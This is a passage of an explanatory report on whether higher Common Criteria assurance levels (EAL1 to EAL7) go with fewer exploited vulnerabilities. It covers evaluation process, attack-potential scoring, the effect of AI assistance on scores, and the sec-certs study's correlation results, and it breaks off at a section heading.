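# Do higher Common Criteria assurance levels mean fewer exploited vulnerabilities?

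## What a Common Criteria level certifies

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (Common Criteria or CC, also ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard under which accredited laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. The governments of Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States developed it in the 1990s from three older sets of criteria, so that a company selling to several governments would need only one evaluation. It has been in force since 1999. Vendors submit operating systems, firewalls, office printers and smart cards for evaluation, often because public buyers ask for the certificate. An agency buying a few hundred routers cannot audit their internals itself, so it relies on a laboratory's evaluation.

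Most of these certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which records how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. But buyers often take a high level as a sign that the product will resist attackers better. That is a reasonable guess, since evaluators who see more of a design should find more of its mistakes while the vendor can still correct them. Researchers can check it using public databases, which list flaws later found in certified products and some of the attacks that use them.

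### Who does what

A vendor who wants a certificate hires an accredited laboratory and writes a Security Target. This document lists the vendor's security claims, defines the part of the product they cover, called the Target of Evaluation (TOE), and states what the vendor assumes about the surroundings, for example that only trained staff can reach the device. Vendors can write the claims themselves or take them from a Protection Profile, a shared template of requirements for one kind of product, such as a firewall or a smart card. The choice matters because evaluators check a product only against its Security Target.

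*SoK* (Patel, 2026), by a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory, describes the rest of the process. The evaluators follow the vendor's manuals to set the product up in its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings that the certificate will cover. They run tests, search for vulnerabilities and record evidence for each verdict. A companion standard, the Common Evaluation Methodology, prescribes the steps for every requirement. The findings then go to the national scheme in an evaluation technical report.

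The scheme sets the rules for evaluations in its country and monitors their quality. If its reviewers accept the laboratory's work, it issues the certificate and publishes the Security Target and a certification report, which summarises the evaluation and its result. The technical report stays unpublished, so outsiders can see what the vendor claimed and that the laboratory agreed, but not the full record of what the evaluators tried.

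According to Patel, an evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. More than thirty countries recognise certificates from one another's schemes, but since 2014 they have done so only for levels up to EAL2 and for certificates against Protection Profiles that the countries wrote together.

### Functional and assurance requirements

The standard contains two catalogues of requirements. A functional requirement describes something the product does, such as dropping traffic that matches no firewall rule or locking an account after five wrong passwords. An assurance requirement (SAR) describes work that somebody does to check the product, such as the vendor handing over its source code or the laboratory repeating some of the vendor's tests. Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) defines an EAL as a package of assurance requirements, so the level contains no security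 functions. A vendor who moves from EAL2 to EAL4 gives the evaluators more to read and attack, but does not have to add any features to the product.

Suppose two companies each take a firewall through an EAL4 evaluation. The first company's Security Target includes traffic filtering, encrypted remote administration and a login check for remote administrators. The second company claims only the filtering and assumes that administrators work at a console in a locked room. Both laboratories examine the claimed functions to the same depth, and both firewalls are certified at EAL4. If attackers later find a vulnerability in the second firewall's web login page, it is in a part of the product that the evaluators did not have to examine. A buyer could discover this difference in coverage by comparing the two Security Targets, but not by comparing the levels.

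### The seven levels

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) sets out what each level requires. The table covers the three areas that bear most directly on later vulnerabilities. AVA_VAN, the assurance requirement for vulnerability analysis, has five grades. Grades two to five differ in the attack potential (a points score for the effort an attack takes) that the product must withstand.

| Level and official name | Design evidence | Testing | Vulnerability analysis |
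|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of the interfaces | Evaluators test the product against that description | AVA_VAN.1: search of public sources for possible weaknesses, plus penetration tests |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Adds a basic design and a description of the security architecture | Adds the vendor's own tests, of which evaluators confirm a sample | AVA_VAN.2: analysis of the design documents; basic attack potential |
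| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Fuller account of interfaces and design | Adds an analysis of test coverage, and tests of the basic design | AVA_VAN.2, as at EAL2 |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Adds a modular design and the source code or hardware equivalent, of which evaluators study a part | As at EAL3 | AVA_VAN.3: source code becomes part of the analysis; enhanced-basic attack potential |
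| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design; well-structured internals | Tests reach the individual modules | AVA_VAN.4: methodical analysis; moderate attack potential |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal model of selected security policies and a complete mapping of the source code; internals of minimal complexity | Rigorous coverage analysis; ordered tests | AVA_VAN.5: advanced methodical analysis; high attack potential |
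| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design | Tests reach the source code; evaluators confirm all of the vendor's results | AVA_VAN.5, as at EAL6 |

A semi-formal description uses a notation with fixed syntax and defined meaning, while a formal one is based on mathematics, which makes proofs possible. The table leaves out the requirements on the vendor's working practices, which also increase with the level. Evaluators look at version control and delivery from EAL2, and at the security of the development site from EAL3. The table follows the 2022 text. A new edition has since replaced the ISO version of Part 5, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022).

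The steps between levels are uneven. EAL3 requires more design evidence and testing than EAL2, but the same grade of vulnerability analysis. EAL4 keeps EAL3's testing requirements but gives evaluators the source code and requires them to consider a stronger attacker. EAL7 adds mathematical and testing requirements to EAL6 but keeps the same vulnerability analysis. If evaluation prevents attacks mainly because experts hunt for weaknesses, there should be a difference between EAL3 and EAL4, but there is much less reason to expect one between EAL2 and EAL3.

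The levels also suit different products. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that a vendor can probably afford to apply to an existing product line. A product at EAL5 was probably designed for that level from the start, and EAL7 is practical only for products whose narrow function allows extensive formal analysis.

Many certificates show a plus sign after the number. EAL4+ means that the vendor added assurance requirements to the standard EAL4 package or replaced one of them with a stricter version. The vendor must justify the change and cannot remove a requirement. The plus sign does not show what was added. One EAL4+ product may have added only a check on flaw remediation, the vendor's procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting them. Another may have gone from AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5, which is the level of vulnerability analysis required for EAL7. None of the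 seven standard packages includes flaw remediation, though it is perhaps the assurance requirement most relevant to what happens once customers are using the product.

Few certified products have a plain EAL without a plus sign. Common Criteria's *Certified Products List*, whose figures run into 2025, contains 1,794 products with current certificates. Of these, 1,273 have an EAL, and 1,117 of those have a plus sign. EAL4+ is the most common level with 370 products, followed by EAL5+ with 337. Only five products have reached EAL7 or EAL7+. A further 473 have no level, including all 186 from the United States, whose scheme no longer uses EALs and certifies only against Protection Profiles.

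The French, Dutch and German schemes issued 500 of the 519 current certificates at EAL5 or above. Chips and smart cards are by far the largest product category, with 708 entries, compared with 237 for network equipment and 39 for operating systems.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate establishes only that a specific version of a product, in a specific configuration, met the claims in its Security Target. An accredited laboratory reaches that verdict by the prescribed method, and a national scheme reviews its work. Patel explains that the certificate does not mean the product is free of vulnerabilities, and that it does not cover features outside the evaluation boundary, other settings or the next software version. A vendor can therefore obtain a certificate for a product whose most popular features no evaluator examined.

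The introduction to Part 1 of Common Criteria contains much the same warning. An evaluation is meaningful only in relation to the security properties the laboratory examined and the methods it used, and purchasers should consider whether these fit their own situation. A successful attack on a certified product therefore does not by itself show that the certificate was wrong. The attackers may have exploited a feature outside the boundary, or a version the vendor released a year later. They may also have exploited a flaw inside the boundary that the evaluators should have caught. Only this last case counts directly against the evaluation, so anyone judging the levels has to separate it from the others.

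### A flaw, a report, an attack

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered public record of one vulnerability. Many CVEs come with a CVSS base score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. Analysts calculate it from how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw, and how much an attack would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. The base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

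The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept since November 2021, lists vulnerabilities that attackers have used. CISA adds a vulnerability when it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and users have a clear remedy, such as a patch. An entry is therefore strong evidence of exploitation, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of safety, because attacks that nobody notices or that victims don't disclose never reach the catalogue.

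These records measure different things and are easily confused. If a programmer forgot to limit the length of the password field on the firewall's web login page, the flaw exists from the day the product ships, although nobody knows about it. It becomes a reported flaw when a researcher finds it, perhaps years later, and it receives a CVE number. Whether an attacker can exploit it depends partly on whether the page is open to the whole internet or only to one machine in a locked room, and on whether another protection in the software reduces the error to a harmless crash. The flaw has been exploited only when someone has used it against a real victim, which sometimes happens for months before anyone else reports it.

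An evaluation can affect some of these outcomes more directly than others. Better design evidence and more testing should reduce the number of flaws. Vulnerability analysis addresses the flaws that an attacker of a given strength could exploit in the evaluated configuration. The number of reports depends heavily on how many researchers later study the product, and attacks depend heavily on whether criminals and intelligence services want to target its users. The laboratory has little influence on either. A raw count of CVEs therefore reflects both how many flaws a product has and how much researchers study it.

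### Confidence and failure rates

Part 3 of Common Criteria (2012), which contains the assurance requirements, defines assurance as "grounds for confidence that an IT product meets its security objectives". It asserts that greater evaluation effort yields greater assurance, and that effort can grow in three ways: evaluators cover more of the product, examine it in finer detail, or work in a more structured and formal manner. The goal is the least effort that gives the necessary level of assurance. Nothing in this account predicts how many vulnerabilities will be exploited.

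The chapter separates the likelihood that vulnerabilities arise from the ability of someone to exploit them, and both from the damage that follows. It traces vulnerabilities to failures in requirements, development and operation. Evaluators can influence operational failures only through the vendor's guidance, because the buyer runs the product. But the chapter quantifies none of this. It gives no failure rate for EAL2 or EAL4, and no estimate of how many flaws or attacks a step up the scale should prevent.

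The fifth edition of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (May 2026), keeps the chapter. The main changes it lists are revised terminology and the addition of a missing requirement. The scheme therefore still assumes that more effort brings more assurance, and a buyer who expects fewer break-ins from a higher level is making a second assumption. This report tests the second assumption, that products with a higher EAL later turn out to have fewer, less severe and less often exploited vulnerabilities than comparable products with a lower EAL.

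## How evaluators decide which attacks a product must resist

In the part of an evaluation called vulnerability analysis, the laboratory's evaluators look for weaknesses in the product, try to exploit them, and score each successful attack by the effort it takes. The product passes if every successful attack takes more effort than the limit for its level. A certified product can therefore contain weaknesses that its evaluators found and recorded but judged hard enough to exploit.

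### From search to verdict

*Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the Common Criteria companion standard that laboratories follow, sets out the steps. For example, the Security Target of the first firewall in the previous section includes a login check for remote administrators. The evaluators first confirm that their test unit has the version and settings named in the Security Target, and that they have installed it as the vendor's manual instructs.

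They then search public sources, such as vulnerability databases, for weaknesses the firewall might have. A guide by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, recommends also looking up competing products and the components inside the firewall. If the vendor uses the OpenSSL library for encryption, flaws in OpenSSL may also affect the firewall. A flaw in a competitor's firewall is a reason to test for the same mistake in this one.

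From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the evaluators also use the vendor's design documents to form hypotheses about possible weaknesses. Following the methodology, they consider bypassing, tampering, direct attacks, monitoring and misuse. An attacker might bypass the firewall's login page by typing the address of an administration page directly, or tamper with the firewall by sending the login page an overlong input that overwrites the product's memory. Guessing passwords is a direct attack, and reading them as they cross the network is monitoring. Misuse covers unclear manuals, such as one that leads an administrator to run the firewall with its limit on password attempts switched off. The evaluators rank their hypotheses by how likely the weakness is to exist, how much effort an attack would take and how much control it would give the attacker.

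Evaluators rule out some hypothesized attacks before testing them. If the Security Target assumes that the product is in a locked room, they exclude attacks that require opening the case. IPA adds that a flaw that only lets attackers make the product unavailable is not a vulnerability in a Common Criteria evaluation unless it compromises a security function in the Security Target. The same flaw can still receive a CVE number, so a product can have public vulnerability records for problems that its evaluators had no reason to act on.

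The evaluators turn the remaining hypotheses into penetration tests and describe them in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat. They can skip a test if the attack would clearly take more effort than the limit. When a test succeeds, they score the attack, and the product fails if even one successful attack is within the limit. They list weaknesses above the limit as residual vulnerabilities in the unpublished technical report.

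### What changes from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5

The table combines each level's AVA_VAN grade, from Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022), with the pass marks in the methodology. The last column gives the lowest score a successful attack can have without failing the product.

| Grade | Levels | What the evaluators work from | Attacker the product must withstand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Public sources, the manuals and the product itself | Basic | 10 points |
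| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Adds the interface specification, design and security architecture | Basic | 10 points |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | Adds part of the source code, and academic research among the public sources | Enhanced-Basic | 14 points |
| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | All the design evidence, following a plan that the evaluators write in advance | Moderate | 20 points |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | An advanced form of the same planned analysis | High | 25 points |

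Higher grades generally give evaluators more material to search and require products to resist attacks that take more effort, but a higher grade does not always do both. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 require products to resist the same level of attack effort, but evaluators at AVA_VAN.2 can also search the design documents for weaknesses in the product. This makes them more likely to find a flaw that would fail the product under either grade.

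At AVA_VAN.3 the evaluators also follow up "areas of concern". These are parts of the product that meet the requirements but seem likely to contain mistakes, such as an unnecessarily complicated interface, even if the evaluators don't yet know of an attack. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 they must plan their search beforehand rather than let such impressions guide it. The plan must state which documents they will examine and what they will look for in them, for example malformed input at every interface an attacker can reach.

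According to IPA, evaluators at EAL4 and above must also use the flaw hypothesis methodology, an established way of searching for vulnerabilities. When they confirm a flaw, they identify the kind of mistake that caused it and look for the same mistake elsewhere. For example, if an attacker can bypass an access check because the product pauses between checking the permission and opening the file, the evaluators look for similar delays wherever the product checks data before using it. They also look for flaws that an attacker could combine. One interface might expose secret data to anyone who can change a configuration file, while another lets attackers change files but not read the secrets. Each flaw looks harmless alone, but an attacker who uses both can read the data.

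The evaluators finally report the flaws to the vendor, who corrects them. This is the most direct way a deeper evaluation could prevent later attacks. Researchers testing for this effect need the AVA_VAN grade as well as the EAL, because the plus sign in EAL4+ can stand for a higher AVA_VAN grade.

### How the scoring works

The score for an attack is the sum of its points on five factors. The methodology assigns them as follows.

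| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness and exploit it | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; each further month, up to six, raises this to 7, 10, 13, 15 and then 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient person 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted, such as documents under a non-disclosure agreement 3; sensitive, known only to certain teams at the vendor 7; critical, known only to a few people 11 |
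| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access, or none needed 0; easy, under a day and fewer than ten copies of the product 1; moderate, under a month and fewer than a hundred copies 4; difficult, at least a month or a hundred copies 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

If the attacker cannot get enough access for the attack to work, the evaluators treat the weakness as unexploitable and add no points.

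An attacker with Basic attack potential could carry out an attack that totals 0 to 9 points. A total of 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic potential, 14 to 19 Moderate, and 20 to 24 High, while 25 or more is beyond High. An EAL4 product must withstand an Enhanced-Basic attacker, so it passes only if every attack that works scores at least 14. In the methodology's example, a product evaluated at AVA_VAN.5 fails because a 21-point attack succeeds, even though that attack requires High potential.

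Another example in the methodology shows that a plausible defence can be weak. Users choose a passcode of four to six different digits, and the system rejects runs such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. A terminal locks for an hour after six wrong attempts, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes without locking the terminal. Finding a four-digit code this way takes 2,513 attempts on average, or about 42 hours. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals. The attack scores one point, for taking more than a day, and the system would fail at every grade.

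Evaluators can assign points between the values in the table, and national schemes can adjust the table to a technology. Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven". Neighbouring grades are four to six points apart, so rating the attacker "expert" instead of "proficient", which adds three points, can decide whether a product passes.

The table also has no points for motivation, although motivation is part of attack potential under the methodology. The stated reason is that the probability of an attack is difficult to derive from attackers' motivation. A score therefore estimates how hard an attack is and does not predict how many people will try it.

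Smart cards have their own scoring rules. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. It assumes that a second attacker repeats the attack using a script from the first. Needing an expert adds five points in the finding phase and four in the repeating phase, and evaluators sum the two phases. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, the second phase adds no points, because anyone who receives the key can use it. ENISA calls the assumption of full sharing a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves.

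The thresholds differ too. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chip technology, lists 16 points as the minimum for resistance to Basic attackers and 31 for High attackers. A score of 25 therefore means something different on a smart card than on a firewall.

### The same flaw before and after publication

Suppose that evaluators are assessing the firewall for EAL4 and find the flaw from the previous section, a missing length limit on the password field of its web login page. They estimate that an expert could download the firewall's software from the vendor's website, find the flaw and write an elaborate program that uses it to take control, all within a month. The attacker would need one firewall to practise on and a few hours of access to the victim's login page.

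The table shows their rating, followed by two later ones. The second rating applies after a researcher has published a description of the flaw, and the third applies after someone has released a tool that automates the attack.

| Factor | Nobody has published the flaw | A description is public | A working tool is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month: 4 | Ten days: 2 | One hour: 0 |
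| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| Levels at which the firewall passes | EAL1 to EAL4 | EAL1 to EAL3 | None |

With 15 points, the flaw is a residual vulnerability, and the firewall can still be certified under the rules. The vendor would probably fix it anyway, but does not have to in order to pass. The description then saves the attacker a few weeks of searching, which lowers the score by two points and puts the firewall below the mark for EAL4. Once the tool is available, the firewall would fail even at EAL1, although its software is the same in all three columns.

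In a similar pair of examples from IPA, an expert who needs two weeks to adapt an existing tool scores 12 points, while an experienced person who only has to download and run one scores 3. According to IPA, the availability of a tool matters more than how sophisticated the underlying method is.

### Why the standard can prescribe only a process

The other assurance requirements compare the product, or the vendor's work, with a description. An evaluator can check whether the tests cover every interface, or whether the source code matches the design, without considering who might attack the product. In vulnerability analysis, the evaluator looks for behaviour that the documents do not describe, and needs a rule for which discoveries matter, because someone with enough time and money can break into almost anything. The standard's rule is that the product must withstand a hypothetical attacker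 of a certain strength, which no other part of an EAL requires.

The standard and the Protection Profiles can prescribe functional tests in detail. If a vendor claims twelve encryption options, the evaluator tries all twelve. But nobody can list undiscovered flaws for the evaluator to check. Patel notes that "there is no work unit for finding an unknown flaw" (a work unit is the smallest step the methodology prescribes). The standard can only require evaluators to search, form hypotheses and test them. How far they get depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time left in the project. Patel argues that, because the vendor chooses the laboratory, there is also commercial pressure against searching further.

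According to Patel, the underlying problem is that an evaluation is bounded, but people can keep discovering vulnerabilities indefinitely. Schemes limit evaluators' work by attack potential, by what public sources contain and by time, and none of these limits apply to real attackers. By ENISA's figures, testing a new smart card chip at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months, and an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it. A generation of cards normally stays in use for three to five years, during which any number of people can study it.

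This part of evaluation is the furthest from Patel's own laboratory experience, so he argues more from the rules and the public record than from first-hand knowledge. The rules mostly support his argument. According to the methodology, evaluators notice some weaknesses through experience while reading the documents, and this way of finding them is not reproducible. IPA nevertheless presents the methodology as one that produces the same results at any accredited laboratory. Two laboratories may well agree on the score for the same attack, but a laboratory cannot score an attack that relies on a flaw it missed.

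One of his objections applies less to the higher grades. Evaluators search public sources by name, so they cannot look up the flaws in an outdated encryption library if they do not know the device contains it. The 2022 rules require a list of third-party components from AVA_VAN.2 upwards, but not at AVA_VAN.1, which should help at the higher grades.

Patel still considers the analysis useful because, when components are listed honestly, it reliably catches known flaws in them and flaws that take little effort to exploit. Higher grades should therefore do most to reduce the kinds of mistakes evaluators already know to look for. They offer less protection against new kinds of attack, such as ROCA, which researchers found in chips certified at high levels.

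### How attackers gain on a rating

A rating describes how difficult an attack is at the time of the evaluation. Attackers can later use faster computers, cheaper equipment and one another's tools, so IPA tells evaluators not to rely on scores from earlier evaluations of similar products. Its guide gives the example of an evaluator considering whether an attacker could steal an encryption key from a computer's memory. The key is only a few bytes among a large amount of data, but internet searches turn up a 2008 research paper with a method for recognising keys and a program that demonstrates it. The attacker could therefore download most of what first seemed to require original research.

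ENISA expects the tables in its smart card rules to need revision from time to time as computing power grows, tools become cheaper and new ones appear. When someone develops a new type of attack, its development time counts towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, evaluators treat the technique as available. Two identical chips evaluated a few years apart could therefore receive different verdicts, although the older certificate would still show the original result.

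Buyers have little chance of noticing that a known weakness has become easier to exploit, because the list of residual vulnerabilities is in the unpublished technical report. In the Swedish scheme, run by the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV), evaluators need to report only the residual vulnerabilities in the next category above the one they tested for. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, these are weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit. If someone later publishes a tool for exploiting a weakness that had required a Moderate attacker, the evaluation file may not mention that weakness.

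### AI and attack potential

The points table has no row for artificial intelligence, so an AI model that helps an attacker would affect the score through the existing factors, mainly time, expertise and equipment. Under the methodology, these factors can already replace one another. For example, software can substitute for time, and freely available tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't.

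A little help from an AI model would be enough to make the firewall fail EAL4. Suppose nobody has published the flaw, but the model lets the expert find it and write the attack program in a week instead of a month. Elapsed time falls from four points to one, and the total falls from 15 to 12, which is too low for EAL4. If the model also lets a proficient person do the expert's work, the total is 9, which is too low for any grade. The firewall fails in both cases even if the evaluators still count the attack program as specialised equipment.

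The model itself would add few points. ENISA counts online services as equipment and, as a guide, treats anything that costs up to €10,000 to buy as standard. That would include many commercial AI subscriptions.

A published tool makes one flaw, or one family of flaws, easier to exploit. An AI model that is good at finding flaws and writing attack programs could lower the scores of many attacks at once, including attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet. Evaluators can use the same models to search for flaws, which should help products still in the laboratory but does not help the ratings of products already certified.

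The EU's smart card rules have not changed in response. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025) lists version 2 of the rules, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable one. Its document history lists two changes from the previous version, neither of which concerns AI. One is a clarification about access to confidential design information, and the other is a reference to a new document on products built from several certified parts.

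## What matching certificates to vulnerability databases shows

The largest test of whether higher assurance levels are associated with fewer vulnerabilities comes from sec-certs, a project at Masaryk University in Czechia. Its software collects public Common Criteria certificates and searches for known vulnerabilities in the certified products. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) found almost no relationship between a product's EAL and its number of known vulnerabilities. Among products with known vulnerabilities, those with higher EALs tended to have somewhat less severe ones. Both results depend on the software matching product names between two databases, and it found no match for 87% of the certificates.

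### From a certificate to a list of CVEs

No official list connects certificates to CVEs, so the researchers used the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), in which the US standards agency NIST adds details to CVE records, including a list of affected products. NIST identifies each product by vendor, name and version in a standard format called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). Once a program has found the CPE record for a certified product, it can look up every CVE that NIST has linked to that record.

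Matching is difficult because vendors write certificate titles freely, while the database uses its own short names. The program first discards CPE records that have a different vendor, a different major or minor version number, or a product name shorter than four characters. It then compares the remaining names with the certificate's title by counting the character insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. It ignores word order and reduces words to their base form, so "libraries" matches "library". It accepts any record whose similarity is above a set threshold.

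If a vendor certifies version 5.1.2 of its firewall and the NVD has a record for version 5.1, the program matches the two and assigns all of version 5.1's CVEs to the certified firewall. The researchers reason that a flaw in 5.1 probably also affects 5.1.2. That is often true, but the vendor may have released 5.1.2 to fix that flaw.

To check the program, two of the researchers independently reviewed its matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and then settled their disagreements. They judged 89% of the matches correct, a measure called precision, and 81% of the certificates had no wrong match. Precision does not account for products that the program should have matched but missed. The project's current documentation, sec-certs' *Understanding automated analysis (heuristics)*, lists this miss rate among the things the team has not measured. It also warns that a product with no match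 has no CVEs listed, whether or not it is affected.

The program matched only 684 certificates, or 13%. Some of the other products have no record in the NVD, perhaps because nobody has reported a flaw in them. Others may be in the database under a name the program did not match.

### How many certified products had known vulnerabilities

The dataset contained 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones, which are no longer valid. The researchers found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of the archived ones (7.4%). They describe these counts as a lower bound because some vulnerabilities never receive a CVE number and some CVE records lack a proper product list.

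Together, the 362 affected products had 3,114 different vulnerabilities. Buffer overflows, the kind of mistake in the firewall's password field, were the most common with 892 CVEs, followed by improper checking of input with 487 and exposure of sensitive information with 349. The mix is much like that in open-source software. The eight most common weaknesses in an earlier study of open-source projects were all among the fifteen most common here. Evaluators know these mistakes well, but the comparison gives no sign that certification makes them rarer relative to unusual ones. However, it combines all assurance levels and cannot show whether certified products have fewer flaws overall.

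Of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products, 59% became public after the certification date and 41% before it. Neither figure is an error rate for the laboratories. Evaluators could not have looked up flaws published after certification, although they might have discovered them themselves. Flaws published before certification more strongly suggest an oversight, because evaluators at every level search public sources. But the vendor may already have patched those flaws in the certified version, and the public documents often do not show which patches a product includes.

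To compare assurance levels, Janovsky and colleagues counted only CVEs published while a product's certificate was valid, about 40% of the total. This excluded many old flaws that vendors had probably fixed. It also gave products with longer-lasting certificates more time to accumulate CVEs.

The researchers also checked whether vulnerabilities lead to early withdrawal. They found 43 certificates valid for less than a year, a period vendors are unlikely to have planned. Only two of these had a matched CVE, so published flaws do not seem to be the usual reason for early withdrawal.

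### How rank correlation works

Because the steps between levels are uneven, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the values themselves and compares only their order.

The table shows the calculation for five imaginary firewalls. The ranks run from the lowest value to the highest.

| Firewall | Level | Rank by level | Average CVSS score | Rank by score | Difference in rank, squared |
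|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | EAL1 | 1 | 7.5 | 4 | 9 |
| B | EAL2 | 2 | 8.1 | 5 | 9 |
| C | EAL3 | 3 | 6.9 | 2 | 1 |
| D | EAL4 | 4 | 7.2 | 3 | 1 |
| E | EAL5 | 5 | 5.0 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 36. When no values are equal, the correlation ρ (rho) is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of products. Here, ρ is 1 − 216/120, or −0.8. A value of −1 would mean that every step up in level came with a lower score, +1 that every step up came with a higher one, and 0 that there was no consistent tendency. Products with equal values share the average of their ranks, which requires a slightly longer formula.

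Squaring ρ gives the share of the variation in one ranking that is associated with the other. In the example, that share is 64%, so level and severity are closely related. The remaining 36% reflects other differences between the firewalls.

Each correlation also has a p-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least this negative if no relationship existed. Janovsky and colleagues treated p-values below 0.01 as significant.

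### Results for levels and single requirements

The researchers tested the EAL and nine families of assurance requirements. A family is a single requirement with its grades, such as AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Negative values in the table mean that products with a higher grade had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

| Level or requirement | Certificates | Number of CVEs | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
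| EAL | 2,927 | −0.02 (p = 0.16) | −0.28 (p < 0.0001) |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | 2,606 | −0.08 (p < 0.0001) | −0.34 (p < 0.0001) |
| Configuration management capabilities (ALC_CMC) | 2,578 | −0.08 (p < 0.0001) | −0.35 (p < 0.0001) |
| Configuration management scope (ALC_CMS) | 2,583 | −0.07 (p < 0.0001) | −0.35 (p < 0.0001) |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | 2,419 | −0.03 (p = 0.09) | −0.33 (p < 0.0001) |
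| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | 3,321 | −0.05 (p = 0.002) | −0.29 (p < 0.0001) |
| Interface specification (ADV_FSP) | 3,371 | −0.06 (p = 0.0004) | −0.24 (p < 0.0001) |
| Security objectives (ASE_OBJ) | 2,080 | −0.07 (p = 0.001) | −0.14 (p = 0.04) |
| Security requirements (ASE_REQ) | 2,120 | −0.07 (p = 0.0003) | −0.12 (p = 0.06) |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | 1,684 | +0.06 (p = 0.99) | +0.14 (p = 0.95) |

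The correlation between EAL and the number of CVEs is −0.02, which is not statistically significant. Seven of the nine requirements have a significant negative correlation with the number of CVEs, but even a correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. Correlations this weak can be significant because the samples contain several thousand certificates.

The correlations with severity are larger, at −0.28 for the EAL and between −0.24 and −0.35 for six requirements. Janovsky and colleagues call this a strong relationship. Squared, however, the correlations represent only 8% of the variation in ranks for the EAL and 6% to 12% for the six requirements. A buyer who knows a product's level therefore knows only a little about how severe its reported vulnerabilities will be on average.

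AVA_VAN, which should matter most, correlates more closely with both outcomes than the EAL does, but so do the two requirements on configuration management, which cover how the vendor identifies versions and tracks the product's parts. There is no obvious reason why better version control should make vulnerabilities milder. The more likely explanation is that these grades rise together, since a vendor who moves from EAL2 to EAL4 gets a higher grade in several families at once. The correlations therefore cannot show which requirement made the difference, or whether any did.

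The nine families tested do not include the requirement to give evaluators source code, which starts at EAL4. The researchers tested only families with more than 100 affected certificates and at least two grades that each had more than 40. The study therefore has no separate result for one of the biggest differences between EAL3 and EAL4.

### Most of the zeros are missing data

The calculation for the number of CVEs includes 2,927 certificates, but the program found a product record in the NVD for only 684 certificates in the entire dataset. So at least 2,243 of the 2,927, or 77%, counted as having zero CVEs because the program found no record for them. Some of these products may have no known flaws, but the data don't show which ones those are and which ones the program missed.

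This can distort the ranking badly. A small vendor's EAL2 firewall with no NVD record would rank above a large vendor's EAL4+ firewall with forty CVEs, even if no researcher had ever examined the small vendor's product. Large vendors' products are probably easier to match and attract more researchers. If they also tend to have higher assurance levels, the extra CVEs could hide a real benefit of evaluation.

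The large number of certificates with no CVEs also limits how negative the correlation can be. If about 7% of certificates have a CVE, as in the whole dataset, and the levels are fairly evenly spread, ρ would reach only about −0.4 even if every affected product had a lower level than every unaffected one. Compared with that limit, −0.08 is still weak, but not quite as weak as it looks compared with −1.

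Errors in the grades add to the problem. The project's software takes some grades from keyword searches of the Security Target and the certification report. According to sec-certs, if one document mentions several grades of the same requirement, the software records the highest. A Security Target that mentions AVA_VAN.5 only for comparison could therefore lead the software to record a grade the product never had. Random errors of this kind usually push correlations towards zero.

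The result for the number of CVEs does not support the belief that a higher EAL means fewer vulnerabilities, but so much data is missing that a moderate benefit could go undetected.

### The severity result covers far fewer products

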